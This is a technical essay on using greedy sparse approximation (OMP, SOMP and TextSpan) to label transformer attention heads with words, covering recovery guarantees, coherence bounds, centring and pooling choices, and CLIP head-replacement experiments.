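Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the main directions in which data vary. After subtracting the average from X, it picks the unit-length direction v that maximises vXᵀXvᵀ, then the best direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. On centred data, the first round of SOMP with summed squares maximises the same expression, but only over the m atoms. Basile and colleagues make this comparison in the *ResiDual* paper, describing sparse approximation of heads as akin to PCA over a discrete set of vectors. Later rounds of SOMP resemble PCA less closely because atoms are rarely perpendicular to one another.

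In the example with three atoms, XᵀX has 1.04 on the diagonal and 0.4 elsewhere. The direction (1, 1)/√2 gives the highest value of any in the plane, 1.44. The method selects "month" because that atom happens to lie along the first principal direction of the uncentred data.

So two datasets with the same second moments get the same support, even if their examples have little in common. Replacing the two examples with (0.85, 0.85) and (0.57, −0.57) leaves XᵀX the same up to rounding, so summed squares again gives "month" a score of 1.44 and the other two atoms 1.04. But the old dataset had a July example and a December example, while the new one has an example in which both months are equally present and another that contrasts them. With the sum of absolute values, the first choice changes, because "July" and "December" now score 1.41 each and "month" only 1.2.

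The list therefore can't show that each of a head's outputs is a combination of a few named features. It describes the main directions in which the outputs extend. SOMP with summed squares would return essentially the same list of words for a large sample of random Gaussian vectors with the same second moments as the outputs, even though those vectors weren't built from a few atoms.

PCA also sets an upper limit on how much variance a list of words can explain, because no K directions account for more variance than the first K principal components. In a set of large vision transformers, Basile and colleagues found that the first component accounted, on average, for about 50% of a head's variance in early layers but only about 10% in late layers. If the first component accounts for 10%, one word can explain at most 10% of the variance, and five words at most 50%, since no later component accounts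 for more than the first. The words will normally explain less than this, because atoms seldom point exactly along the principal components.

The same researchers tested how much of a head's description comes from its first component alone, and found that this varies between heads. For each head in the last four layers of OpenCLIP-L, a version of CLIP, they ran ordinary OMP on the first component and compared the resulting five descriptions with the five that TextSpan chose for the whole head. For head 8 of layer 22, the two sets were extremely similar, with an agreement score of almost five standard deviations. For head 8 of layer 20, Maiorca reports that they differed substantially and shared only some broad themes.

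Second moments also depend on the inputs. Maiorca compared the principal components of each head on ImageNet with those on 13 other datasets, including one of random pixels. In OpenCLIP-L, the heads in the first layers had almost the same components on every dataset, and the similarity declined with depth. We should therefore expect lists for early heads to carry over between datasets more reliably than lists for late heads. A list for a late head should always come with the name of the dataset.

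### Subtracting the average

The comparison with PCA assumes centred data, and centring can change the list more than the choice of pooling rule does. The average of the two original examples is (0.6, 0.6). Subtracting it leaves (0.4, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.4). Both are perpendicular to "month", so "month" scores zero under all four rules. "July" and "December" tie.

Without centring, the method chose "month" because both examples contain the same amount of it. Of the 2.08 units of squared length in the data, 1.44 come from the average and 0.64 from the differences between the examples. The uncentred list therefore mostly describes the average.

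The variance of an atom's dot products is the average squared dot product after we subtract the mean, so the variance rule on raw data gives the same ranking as summed squares on centred data. This remains true in later rounds, because subtracting the average before or after the projection gives the same result. The sum of absolute values does not subtract the mean. The pseudocode in *Head Pursuit* uses that sum and starts from the head's raw outputs without centring them, so a large constant component could determine which atom is chosen first.

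A constant component may still be worth knowing about. For example, if a head raises the score of "the" on every input, centring would hide that effect. One solution is to report two lists, one from OMP on the average vector and one from SOMP on the centred examples.

### Averaging over tokens

A head adds a vector at every position in a prompt, so someone has to decide what counts as one example. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile and colleagues averaged these vectors over the tokens of each prompt before running SOMP, so each row of X represents a whole question. For models that also take images, they averaged over image patches.

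Averaging over positions weakens anything the head adds at only a few of them. If the head adds one unit of "July" at one position in a 20-token question, the average contains 0.05 units, and in a 40-token question it contains 0.025. A component added at every position keeps its full strength. When atoms are scored by summed squares, the single addition in the 20-token question therefore counts 1/400 as much as a component of one unit at every position. Additions with opposite signs can cancel completely, even though each affected the model.

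Fixed wording in a prompt can make this worse. The TriviaQA template in *Head Pursuit* opens with an instruction to answer in one to three words. Mistral-7B processes text from left to right, so a head's outputs over that instruction are identical for every question. If the average includes those positions, every row of X contains the same vector divided by the length of that row's prompt. Centring removes most of this shared component, but some remains because prompt lengths differ.

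One alternative to averaging is to make every token its own row. This keeps what happens at single positions, but long prompts and common tokens such as commas contribute more rows. We could also use only the last position, where the model is about to produce its answer. That fits the question of how a head contributes to the answer, but it misses whatever the head does earlier in the prompt for other heads to use. Averaging reduces variation unrelated to the prompt's topic, and it may be the best of the three for finding a broad theme.

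### Computing cost for 32,000 tokens

A single graphics processor can easily run SOMP with a full vocabulary. Mistral-7B's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, and its vectors have 4,096 dimensions. With 1,000 examples, scoring every atom against every residual takes 32,000 × 4,096 × 1,000 multiplications, or about 131 billion per round. A processor that performs 10 trillion multiplications per second does this in 0.013 seconds. Five rounds for each of the model's 1,024 heads would take about a minute, and 50 rounds about 11 minutes. Basile and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single H100 processor.

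Only the first round needs the full calculation. Let q be the vector of length 1 along the part of the new atom that lies outside the old span. The refit changes the residuals from R to R − (Rqᵀ)q, so the dot products with all the atoms change from RDᵀ to

RDᵀ − (Rqᵀ)(qDᵀ)

Computing the correction takes about 0.17 billion multiplications, roughly 1/800 of a full round. It requires storing 32 million dot products, which take up 128 megabytes at four bytes each.

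With one row per token, n can reach a million, and a full round would then take about 131 trillion multiplications. The second-moment form reduces this. Building XᵀX takes about 17 trillion multiplications, once, and scoring all the atoms with it takes about 0.5 trillion per round. The program can also discard each example after adding it to the matrix. The second-moment form works for summed squares and for the variance rule (which also needs the average vector), but not for the sum of absolute values. With only 1,000 examples, it would be slower than the direct method because the matrix has more rows than the dataset.

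Tropp and colleagues also mention that the algorithm could save computation by accepting any atom whose score is within a constant factor of the best. That may be fine for compressing a signal, but it works poorly for an explanation, because a lower-scoring atom has a different name and choosing it changes what the explanation says.

### More examples, steadier lists

The main argument for a shared support is that many examples provide more evidence about it than one. Tropp and colleagues tested this by making several copies of a signal and adding separate random noise to each. The signal was a sum of two to four atoms from a dictionary of 512 atoms in 256 dimensions. Over 1,000 trials per setting, SOMP missed a smaller share of the true atoms as the number of copies rose from two to six, at every noise level they tried. But at moderate noise, with the signal about 20 times as powerful as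 the noise, SOMP still couldn't reliably find three atoms.

Another test used noiseless signals built from the same atoms with different random coefficients. In 128 dimensions, two such signals were usually enough to recover most of the shared atoms, even when they shared 90. Using two signals worked only slightly better than using one.

Eldar and Rauhut (2009), in *Average Case Analysis of Multichannel Sparse Recovery Using Convex Relaxation*, point out that standard guarantees for recovering a shared support are no better than those for a single vector. Those guarantees have to cover the worst case, in which every example is identical and the extra copies add no information. When the coefficients are random, however, the probability of failure falls exponentially with the number of examples, under mild conditions on the dictionary and the number of atoms. Eldar and Rauhut prove this for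 a convex relative of SOMP that minimises the sum of the lengths of the columns of W, and they tighten earlier bounds of the same kind for SOMP itself. The bounds for SOMP are weaker, but it often did best in simulations.

The copies in Tropp and colleagues' experiment helped because each had its own noise, which partly averaged out. With neural representations, running the same prompt twice normally gives the same vector, so repetition adds nothing. A thousand questions on varied subjects should give a much steadier list of atoms than a thousand paraphrases of one question. The exponential gain also assumes that all the examples share a small support, which is part of what we are trying to find out for a head.

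### A list for the head and not for the example

Tropp and colleagues also gave SOMP signals that broke this assumption, each with its own randomly chosen atoms. SOMP always returned atoms that at least one of the signals used, and the remaining error came entirely from the atoms that didn't fit in the list. This is reasonable behaviour, but if a head had 1,000 examples that each used five atoms of their own, the examples could involve up to 5,000 atoms, and the list would include only five of them. That list would look just as tidy as the list for a head that really has five themes.

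SOMP is most likely to miss rare features. For example, a head might respond to months in 95% of the examples and to chess openings in the other 5%. With K = 5 and p = 1, the list may contain five months and no chess terms, because the fifth month still has a higher total than the first chess term. We can raise K, or run SOMP again on the examples with the largest residuals, which should be the ones about chess.

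The atom that best summarises a set of examples together may not be the best atom for any one of them. OMP with K = 1, run separately on the two month examples, picks "July" for one and "December" for the other, and each word leaves only 4% of its example's squared length unexplained. SOMP's shared choice, "month", leaves 31% of each unexplained. A vote among the separate lists would give "July" and "December" one vote each and "month" none.

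The coefficients show some of the differences between examples that the shared list of atoms omits. Row i of W shows which atoms example i uses and with which sign, and the length of residual i shows how much of that example the atoms leave unexplained. If explained variance is 60% overall, it could be near 60% for every example, or near 100% for some and close to zero for the rest. The list of words is the same in both cases, so anyone who publishes one should also report how explained variance differs across examples.

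## When greedy selection finds the right atoms

An algorithm can approximate a vector well using the wrong atoms. This doesn't matter for compression, where any short list with a small residual will do. Explanation is harder, because the list must contain the atoms that generated the vector. If a network produced x by adding a "red" direction and an "apple" direction, another pair of words that fits almost as well would mislead us. Approximation and recovery are therefore separate problems with separate theorems. Recovery also assumes that a few atoms in the dictionary did generate x, which is a hypothesis when x is the output of an attention head.

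### The "ripe fruit" example

Take three atoms of length 1: "red" = (1, 0, 0), "apple" = (0, 1, 0) and "ripe fruit" = (0.7, 0.7, 0.141). Let x = red + apple = (1, 1, 0). The dot products of x with "red" and "apple" are both 1, but its dot product with "ripe fruit" is 1.4, so OMP wrongly picks "ripe fruit" first.

| Round | OMP picks | Coefficients (ripe fruit, red, apple) | Squared length left in the residual |
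|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ripe fruit | 1.4, –, – | 2% |
| 2 | red (tied with apple) | 1.37, 0.04, – | 1.96% |
| 3 | apple | 0, 1, 1 | 0% |

With K = 2, the list is "ripe fruit" and "red", which leaves an error even though "red" and "apple" fit x exactly. The approximation is still good, since one atom already explains 98% of the squared length, but the list includes only one of the two atoms that make up x.

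The third round corrects the coefficients, but only because the dictionary is so small. If we add a fourth atom, "shiny" = (0, 0, 1), OMP selects it in the second round by a wide margin, because the residual points mostly in the opposite direction. OMP then stops with x = 1.43 ripe fruit − 0.20 shiny. This sum is exact and uses two atoms, as red + apple does, so we can't determine from x alone which pair generated it.

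Recovery therefore needs a dictionary in which short sums are unique. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. According to a theorem that Tropp takes from earlier work, every sum of K atoms can be written with K atoms in only one way if and only if K is less than half the spark. Our four atoms have a spark of 4, so only sums of a single atom are guaranteed to be unique.

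### The exact recovery condition

Tropp also proved a condition under which OMP can't be fooled in this way. Suppose that x is an exact sum of the K atoms in a support S, and that no shorter sum equals x. For any atom ψ outside S, find the combination c₁D₁ + … + c_K D_K of the atoms in S that comes nearest to ψ. The exact recovery condition is

|c₁| + … + |c_K| < 1 for every atom ψ outside S

If it holds, OMP finds S in K rounds, whatever coefficients the atoms have in x.

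The proof needs only one inequality. The first residual r is x itself, which lies in the span of S. The part of ψ that the combination misses is perpendicular to that span, so it adds nothing to the dot product with r, and

r · ψ = c₁(r · D₁) + … + c_K(r · D_K)

The absolute value of the right-hand side is at most |c₁| + … + |c_K| times the largest |r · Dⱼ| in S. If the sum |c₁| + … + |c_K| is below 1, some atom in S has a larger absolute inner product with r than ψ does. OMP therefore picks an atom from S, the new residual still lies in the span of S, and the same argument applies to the next round. Since OMP never picks an atom twice, it selects every atom in S after K rounds.

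In the example, the nearest combination to "ripe fruit" is 0.7 red + 0.7 apple. Its coefficients sum to 1.4, which breaks the condition.

Near-synonyms do less harm here than one might expect. In the earlier example of "car", "red" and "automobile", the combination closest to "automobile" is 0.96 car, so the sum stays below 1 and "automobile" can't displace the correct pair. The dangerous atoms combine several members of the support, as "ripe fruit" does and a word like "month" might. A dictionary of ordinary words has plenty of these, because a general term or a compound phrase often lies between more specific ones.

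OMP can still recover some sums of a support's atoms when the condition fails for that support. If x = red + t · apple with t between 0 and 1, OMP picks "ripe fruit" first only when t is above 3/7, or about 0.43. When t is smaller, it picks "red" first and then "apple". It also succeeds on red − apple, which has a dot product of zero with "ripe fruit". Tropp's converse theorem says that if all sums of K atoms are unique and the condition fails for some support, OMP fails on at least one vector in the span of that support. The worst cases are vectors like red + apple, whose dot products with all the correct atoms are equally large and have signs that favour a wrong atom. Soussen and colleagues proved that some dictionaries have supports that OMP never recovers, whatever the coefficients.

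Switching algorithms doesn't give a better guarantee. Soussen and colleagues showed that the same condition suffices for orthogonal least squares, and Tropp showed this for basis pursuit, the convex method that finds the exact sum with the smallest total of absolute coefficients. Tropp mentions empirical evidence that basis pursuit is more powerful than OMP in general, and it does find red + apple in the dictionary of three atoms, where no other exact sum exists. But once "shiny" is added to the dictionary, basis pursuit also selects "ripe fruit" and "shiny", because their absolute coefficients total 1.63, compared with 2 for the correct pair.

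### Coherence and the length of a reliable list

To check the condition we would have to know the true support, which is what we are looking for. A cruder test uses only the dictionary. Its mutual coherence μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms. Tropp's bound says that OMP recovers every sum of K atoms if

K < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

The bound follows from the exact recovery condition. An outside atom ψ has K dot products with the support, each at most μ, so they sum to at most Kμ. Converting these dot products into coefficients requires correcting for overlap within the support, which can increase the total by a factor of at most 1/(1 − (K − 1)μ). The coefficients therefore sum to at most Kμ/(1 − (K − 1)μ), which is below 1 when (2K − 1)μ < 1. This is the bound rearranged.

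A coherence of 0.1 gives K < 5.5, which guarantees recovery of up to five atoms, while a coherence of 0.5 gives K < 1.5 and guarantees only one. To guarantee a list of two words, every pair of atoms in the dictionary must have a cosine similarity below 1/3. For a list of ten, the similarity must be below 1/19.

Since atoms that outnumber the dimensions must overlap, a large dictionary can't have arbitrarily low coherence. Tropp gives the minimum for m atoms in d dimensions:

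μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

For 32,000 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, the size of Mistral-7B's unembedding matrix, the lowest possible coherence is about 0.015. The coherence bound can therefore guarantee recovery of at most 34 atoms for any dictionary of that size.

Coherence depends only on the worst pair of atoms, so Tropp also defines the cumulative coherence μ₁(K), the largest total of absolute dot products between one atom and any K others. OMP recovers every sum of K atoms if μ₁(K − 1) + μ₁(K) < 1. This condition can guarantee recovery for much larger K than coherence does. In one of Tropp's examples, each atom has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with its nearest neighbours, 0.04 with the next ones, and so on. The coherence of 0.2 guarantees recovery of sums of up to two atoms, but the cumulative coherence guarantees it for any finite number, because the absolute dot products of one atom with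 all the others add up to less than 0.5.

Dictionaries of words don't resemble that example. A single pair of atoms with a cosine similarity of 0.5 or more violates both bounds for every list longer than one atom, because μ₁(1) and μ₁(2) are then at least 0.5 each. A vocabulary that contains "car", "cars" and "Car" very probably has such a pair.

CLIP's text vectors may also share a common component, as their separation from the image vectors suggests. If that component had a length of 0.6 in every text vector, two phrases with nothing else in common would have a cosine similarity of 0.36, and the coherence bound would fall to one atom even without synonyms. Subtracting the average text vector from the dictionary would remove the shared component, but the synonyms would remain.

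So for realistic dictionaries of words, we should expect no coherence guarantee to hold beyond K = 1, where OMP just picks the most similar atom. Comparing all pairs of rows in a matrix of Mistral-7B's size takes about 2 trillion multiplications, which a graphics processor can do in a fraction of a second, so anyone who publishes a list of words could also publish the dictionary's exact coherence.

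A failed guarantee isn't evidence that a particular list of atoms is wrong, because the bounds have to cover every support and every choice of coefficients, including the least favourable. But without the guarantee, confidence in a list has to come from somewhere else, such as tests of whether it stays the same when the data change.

### Guarantees for the fit alone

Real vectors are almost never exact sums of K atoms. The vectors that are exact sums lie in finitely many K-dimensional subspaces, and as long as K < d, a vector drawn at random from the whole space has probability zero of landing in one of them. For an arbitrary x, Tropp compares OMP's error with that of the best possible K atoms. If μ₁(K) ≤ 1/3, then

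‖x − OMP's reconstruction‖ ≤ √(1 + 6K) · ‖x − best reconstruction‖

For K = 5, OMP's squared error can be up to 31 times the smallest possible. If the best five atoms leave 2% of the squared length unexplained, this guarantees only that OMP leaves no more than 62%. At 4%, the bound exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. Tropp suggests reading the result qualitatively.

His proof also gives a result that is more useful for explanations. If OMP has made only correct choices so far and its current error is larger than that same multiple of the best error, its next choice is also one of the best K atoms. The guarantee covers the early rounds, when much of x is still unexplained, and ends once the error gets close to the smallest that any K atoms can achieve. This gives some reason to trust the first words on a list more than the last ones, although with a coherent dictionary even the first word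 can be wrong, as in the "ripe fruit" example.

In *Submodular meets Spectral* (2011), Das and Kempe proved that greedy algorithms have guarantees even when the atoms aren't nearly perpendicular. They measure success by R², the share of variance that a selection explains, and their bounds depend on the submodularity ratio. This ratio compares the total gain from adding each of several atoms on its own with the gain from adding them all together. When it is high, greedy selection works well, because a set of atoms that helps a lot always contains an atom that helps by itself.

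The "ripe fruit" example shows how the ratio can fall sharply. At the start, "red" and "apple" each explain 1 unit of squared length and together they explain 2, so the ratio is 1. After OMP has picked "ripe fruit", 0.04 units remain. Adding either "red" or "apple" alone removes 0.0008 of them, but adding both removes all 0.04. The ratio is now about 0.04, so the individual gains that a greedy algorithm uses to choose atoms barely reflect the value of adding both.

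In Das and Kempe's experiments on real and synthetic data, the submodularity ratio predicted the performance of greedy algorithms much better than earlier measures did. They argue that their bounds help to explain why these algorithms do well even when the candidates are strongly correlated. These results concern explained variance, however, and a wrong list of atoms can still have an excellent R². "Ripe fruit" and "red", for example, explain 98% of what the best pair explains.

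### Copies and varied examples

The exact recovery condition is also sufficient for SOMP. For each example, the absolute dot product of the residual with ψ is at most |c₁||r · D₁| + … + |c_K||r · D_K|. Adding these inequalities over all examples shows that the total score of ψ is at most |c₁| + … + |c_K| times the highest total score in S, so under the condition SOMP still selects an atom in S.

The worst-case condition can't be weaker for 1,000 examples than for one, because the examples might all be identical and so add no information. A thousand copies of red + apple still lead SOMP to select "ripe fruit". Determe, Louveaux and colleagues (2015) use such copies in *On The Exact Recovery Condition of Simultaneous Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* to show that OMP's known failures also occur in SOMP. They also note that whenever their conditions for SOMP hold, running OMP separately on each example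 would recover the atoms too.

Extra examples help when their coefficients vary. To work out how much, Gribonval, Rauhut and colleagues assumed in *Atoms of all channels, unite!* (2007) that each example combines the same K atoms, with coefficients drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero.

Random coefficients can reduce the effect of overlap between atoms. Suppose that each example is a · red + b · apple, where a and b are independent and equally spread around zero. The dot product with "ripe fruit" is 0.7a + 0.7b, and half the time a and b have opposite signs, so the two terms partly cancel. The typical size of this dot product is √(0.7² + 0.7²) = 0.99 times that of a. This lowers the value for "ripe fruit" from 1.4 to 0.99, just below the critical value of 1. With enough examples, SOMP picks "red" or "apple" first and then finds the other.

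SOMP needs many examples here because the margin is only 1%. With a single example, the random coefficients make OMP pick "ripe fruit" in about 24% of cases. A normal approximation puts the failure rate at about 13% with 1,000 examples and 1% with 10,000. If "ripe fruit" were a little further from the other two, at (0.6, 0.6, 0.53), its coefficients would still sum to 1.2 and break the worst-case condition, but 100 examples would reduce the failure rate to well below 1%.

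For a dictionary as a whole, Gribonval and colleagues assume that every set of K + 1 atoms is close to perpendicular. More exactly, there is a number δ below 1/3 such that the squared length of any sum of K + 1 atoms differs from the sum of its squared coefficients by a fraction of at most δ. Without noise, the probability that SOMP fails to recover a given support is then at most

m · 2ᴷ · exp(−n(1 − 3δ)²/π)

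With m = 32,000, K = 5 and δ = 1/6, this falls below 1% at 232 examples and shrinks tenfold with every 29 more. Because of the factor 2ᴷ, long lists need many more examples. The researchers left open whether this is a real limit of the algorithm or an artefact of their proof.

In a dictionary of d single spikes and d cosine waves, the worst-case theorems cover supports of about √d atoms, while the average-case theorems cover supports that grow in proportion to d. Eldar and Rauhut found the same contrast for their convex method. Randomness also helps with a single vector. *Sparse Approximation and Recovery by Greedy Algorithms* proves that OMP recovers random sparse signals exactly with high probability.

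These results are of limited use to someone with a list of words. The condition on δ fails if any two atoms have a cosine similarity of 1/3 or more, so neither the general theorem nor the coherence bound applies when the list contains near-synonyms. Gribonval and colleagues also have a version for a single support, which can still hold, but applying it requires knowing the support.

The other assumption, that coefficients are independent and centred on zero, matters more. If a feature is either absent or present with a positive strength, a and b are never negative, so their contributions to "ripe fruit" never cancel. Its average score is then 1.4 times that of "red", and more examples make the wrong choice more certain. Centring X removes the positive mean, but SOMP can still choose "ripe fruit" if a and b are correlated. When SOMP scores atoms by summed squares on centred data, "ripe fruit"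 gets 0.98(1 + ρ) times the score of "red", where ρ is the correlation between a and b. "Ripe fruit" therefore scores higher once ρ is just over 0.02, and features in natural text and images are often correlated far more strongly than that.

Whether SOMP is wrong in such a case depends on whether we want to describe the outputs or the mechanism behind them. If redness and apples nearly always occur together in the data, "ripe fruit" may be the better summary of what the head adds, even if the network stores the two features separately.

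### What noise changes

Noise gives a positive score even to an atom unrelated to the signal. SOMP adds up absolute values, and the absolute value of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ averages √(2/π)σ, or about 0.8σ. Noise therefore adds about 0.8σ per example to the score of such an atom in the first round. It adds almost nothing to the score of an atom with a large dot product, because positive and negative errors cancel.

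This can reverse the ranking. Suppose that the best correct atom has a dot product of 1 with every example, while a wrong atom has a dot product of 10 with 9% of them and 0 with the rest. Without noise, the averages are 1 and 0.9, and SOMP chooses correctly. With noise of σ = 1, the correct atom's average rises to about 1.17 and the wrong atom's to about 1.63, because the wrong atom gains 0.8 in each of the 91% of examples where its dot product was zero. More examples make both averages more precise, so the error becomes nearly certain. Determe, Louveaux and colleagues (2016), in *On the Noise Robustness of Simultaneous Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, identified this effect and concluded that perfect recovery without noise doesn't guarantee recovery with noise, even when the number of examples tends to infinity. (Summed squares avoid this particular distortion in the first round, since noise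 adds σ² to every atom's average.)

They also proved when more examples do help. Let g be the margin per example, without noise, between the best correct atom and the best wrong one. If all examples are equally noisy and g is larger than 0.8σ, the probability of a wrong first choice is at most

(m − K + 1) · exp(−n(g − 0.8σ)² / (8σ²))

For 32,000 atoms and K = 5, bringing this below 1% takes 83 examples at a margin of 2σ and about 2,900 at a margin of 1σ. Below 0.8σ, the theorem gives no guarantee for any number of examples. SOMP may still succeed there, because the proof assumes that noise makes only the wrong atoms more likely to be selected.

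The theorem is about independent random errors, such as those of separate sensors. The output of a head in a neural network normally has no such errors, so the "noise" is whatever part of the output the correct atoms can't express. That part may be systematic, for example because the head also writes along a direction for which the dictionary has no atom. It then recurs across prompts, so collecting more of them doesn't average it out, and SOMP will approximate it with the nearest atoms.

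## TextSpan and the roles of CLIP's attention heads

No recovery theorem covers a dictionary full of near-synonyms, so a list of words meant to explain a real network needs support from experiments on that network. For CLIP, much of the evidence comes from Gandelsman and colleagues, who developed TextSpan, an algorithm that labels attention heads with short image descriptions. They applied it to all 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L, a large version of CLIP's image encoder. TextSpan is nearly the same as SOMP, although its steps look different.

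### How TextSpan works

TextSpan takes two matrices, X and D. X contains one head's direct contributions to the representations of n images, projected into the space that CLIP's images and texts share. D contains the text vectors of m candidate descriptions.

```
input:  head outputs X with n rows, descriptions D₁ … Dₘ, limit K
replace each Dⱼ by its projection onto the span of X
S ← empty support
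R ← X
repeat K times:
    j ← the description whose dot products with the rows of R vary most
    add j to S
    v ← Dⱼ
    subtract from each row of R its projection onto v
    subtract from each row of D its projection onto v
output: S and the reconstruction X − R
```

TextSpan first discards the part of each description's vector that lies outside the space of the head's outputs. In each round, it then picks the description along which the outputs vary most from image to image, and removes that direction from both the outputs and the descriptions. If it picks "A photo with the letter V", it scores "A photo with the letter F" in the next round using only the part of its vector that is perpendicular to the first. The aim is to maximise explained variance. PCA solves its version of this problem exactly, but no exact solution exists for a fixed pool of descriptions, so TextSpan chooses them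 greedily.

### Why it chooses the same atoms as SOMP

SOMP keeps its dictionary fixed and refits all the coefficients in every round, while TextSpan changes the dictionary instead of refitting. In the appendix to their *ResiDual* paper, Basile and colleagues proved by induction that the two procedures still produce the same support and residuals.

Suppose that the two algorithms agree up to some round, as they do at the start, when both supports are empty and both residuals equal X. We can split each original atom Dⱼ into a part pⱼ inside the span of the current support and a part uⱼ perpendicular to it. TextSpan has already subtracted every chosen direction from its dictionary, so its current version of the atom is uⱼ, while SOMP still has the whole of Dⱼ. But each residual r is perpendicular to the span of the support, so r · pⱼ = 0 and

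r · Dⱼ = r · pⱼ + r · uⱼ = r · uⱼ

Both algorithms therefore compute the same dot products and choose the same atom.

The two methods also produce the same new residuals. Adding atom j to the support extends its span by one perpendicular direction, that of uⱼ. When SOMP refits, the best reconstruction in the larger span is therefore the old reconstruction plus the projection of r onto uⱼ. TextSpan subtracts that same projection from r, so the argument also applies to the next round.

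In the earlier example with x = 2a + b, both algorithms pick a first, leaving the residual (0, 0.8, 0). SOMP then takes the dot product of this residual with b = (0.6, 0.8, 0). TextSpan removes b's component along a and takes the dot product with the remaining vector, (0, 0.8, 0). Both dot products are 0.64.

The proof requires both algorithms to start from the same dictionary, so either both project it onto the head's span first or neither does. It also requires them to pool the dot products in the same way. TextSpan normally uses the variance and the original SOMP uses the sum of absolute values, so with their usual settings the two can return different lists for the same head. When both conditions hold, TextSpan has all of SOMP's weaknesses, including the tendency to pick an atom like "ripe fruit" when the features that atom combines are correlated.

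Even when the supports agree, TextSpan's coefficients may not show how much of each whole description the sum contains. TextSpan builds x as 2.6a + 1 · (0, 0.8, 0), where the second vector is only the remainder of b. To get those amounts, we have to refit x on the original atoms, which gives x = 2a + b.

### Rescaling gives a different algorithm

TextSpan doesn't rescale the remaining parts of the descriptions to length 1 after each round, and this determines which algorithm it is equivalent to. *Coherence-based Partial Exact Recovery Condition for OMP/OLS* (Herzet, Soussen and colleagues, 2012) shows that dividing each uⱼ by its length turns OMP's selection rule into that of orthogonal least squares (OLS). As Soussen and colleagues point out, the rule then selects the uⱼ with the smallest angle to the residual.

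In the earlier example with the atom e, TextSpan would pick e in the second round, as OMP does. If it rescaled the remainder of b to length 1, it would pick b, as OLS does.

With variance as the pooling rule, rescaling would also make each round pick the description that adds the most explained variance. The rule Gandelsman and colleagues chose therefore doesn't always pick the description that most improves their own objective. Herzet and colleagues suggest that OLS may be the better choice for correlated dictionaries, and a pool with many sentences about letters is correlated. But rescaling also magnifies small remainders, so "car" and "automobile" could both enter a list. I expect a rescaled TextSpan would fit the outputs slightly better and repeat itself more often.

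### Descriptions that lie partly outside the head's span

A text vector represents everything in its sentence, while a head may represent only one aspect of it. The vector for "Photo taken in Paris, France" encodes cities, buildings and photography as well as location. TextSpan first projects each text vector onto the span of the head's outputs, which keeps only the part of the vector within that span.

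Suppose a head's outputs always have a third coordinate of zero, and two text vectors of length 1 are "beach" = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and "umbrella" = (0.28, 0, 0.96). Projecting them onto the span of the outputs shortens them to (0.6, 0, 0) and (0.28, 0, 0). Their dot products with the output (1, 0, 0) are 0.6 and 0.28, so "beach" scores higher. In general, the dot product of a description with an output can't exceed the output's length times the length of the projected description, which puts descriptions that lie mostly outside the span at a disadvantage. If we rescaled both descriptions to length 1 after the projection, they would become identical and the disadvantage would disappear.

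Whole text vectors would give the same dot products in the first round, because the output has no third coordinate. The difference comes afterwards:

| | TextSpan (projected descriptions) | SOMP (whole text vectors) |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | beach | beach |
| Squared length left after it | 0% | 64% |
| Second choice | none needed | umbrella |
| Final sum | 1.67 beach | 2.73 beach − 2.27 umbrella |

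The head's outputs are always zero in the third coordinate, so SOMP adds "umbrella" only to cancel that coordinate of "beach". The projection prevents such corrections. Basile and colleagues describe it as keeping only the head's first principal components. If so, it also stops minor variations in the outputs from affecting SOMP's choices.

However, the projection also makes the fit look better. "Beach" is counted as explaining the whole output, although only 36% of its squared length lies within the head's span. The effect could be large in CLIP. Each head in ViT-L works in 64 dimensions and the shared space has 768, so a random vector would have on average about 8% of its squared length in a head's span. Text vectors aren't random, and a sentence about a place presumably has a larger share in the span of a head that deals with places. Even so, the explained variance from TextSpan may be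 much higher than the same sentences would achieve without the projection.

### Replacing 64 heads with descriptions

Gandelsman and colleagues got their descriptions from GPT-3.5 through ChatGPT. They asked for short, general characteristics that could apply to many kinds of images, and gave examples such as "An image with cold green tones". After looking at the first results, they asked for more sentences of certain types, such as ones about colours and letters. The final pool had 3,498 sentences.

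To test whether the chosen descriptions capture what the heads contribute, the researchers replaced the output of every head in the last four layers with its projection onto the span of that head's descriptions. They also replaced the direct contributions of all MLP layers and earlier attention layers with their averages. With 60 descriptions per head, the modified model classified ImageNet images with 72.77% accuracy, compared with 75.25% for the unmodified model.

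The descriptions may account for only part of this loss of 2.48 percentage points. Averaging the MLP contributions alone caused a loss of 1.13 points, so if the losses are additive, at most 1.35 points come from the descriptions and the early attention layers together.

The high accuracy is weaker evidence for the descriptions than it seems, though. A head's outputs occupy about 64 dimensions, and 60 independent directions within that space cover nearly all of them. Almost any 60 descriptions would then reproduce most of what the head adds. The comparison between different pools at smaller sizes is more informative. The researchers tried 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 descriptions per head, and compared their pool with two others of the same size:

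- the 3,498 most common English words
- 3,498 random vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution, which correspond to no text

The ChatGPT sentences gave higher accuracy than both the common words and the random vectors at every size, which suggests that their vectors lie closer to the directions that matter for classification. The test favours text over random vectors, because CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with the text vectors of the class names. A direction near many text vectors is likely to preserve those comparisons, whether or not its sentence describes the head. The comparison with common words doesn't have this problem, since those are text too.

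The researchers also built a pool of 28,767 sentences by asking ChatGPT for 40 characteristics of each ImageNet class without naming the class. This pool gave higher accuracy than the general one with few descriptions, but about the same accuracy with 60. We would expect this if 60 directions cover nearly all of the head's space.

### Clear roles and mixed lists

For some heads, the first five descriptions are strikingly uniform. The table shows shortened versions of several lists that Gandelsman and colleagues published.

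| Layer, head | First five descriptions | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| 22, 8 | letters V, F, D, T, X | letters |
| 23, 10 | six subjects, four people, number 3, number 10, number fifteen | counting |
| 22, 11 | charcoal gray, sepia, white backdrop, black and white, red | colour |
| 21, 11 | Arizona desert, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro, Cyprus, Seoul | location |
| 22, 1 | semicircular arch, isosceles triangle, oval, rectangular object, sphere | shape |
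| 21, 3 | timekeeping mechanism, Canadian lakes, Andorra, sports challenge, Namib Desert | unclear |
| 22, 9 | food, soap bubbles, music performance, hands in an embrace, futuristic technology | unclear |

Several heads can have the same role. At least four heads in layers 21 and 22 have lists made up mostly of colours, and at least three have lists of places. In layer 20, few lists are about a single property. Head 4's list comes closest, as it is mostly about the number of people.

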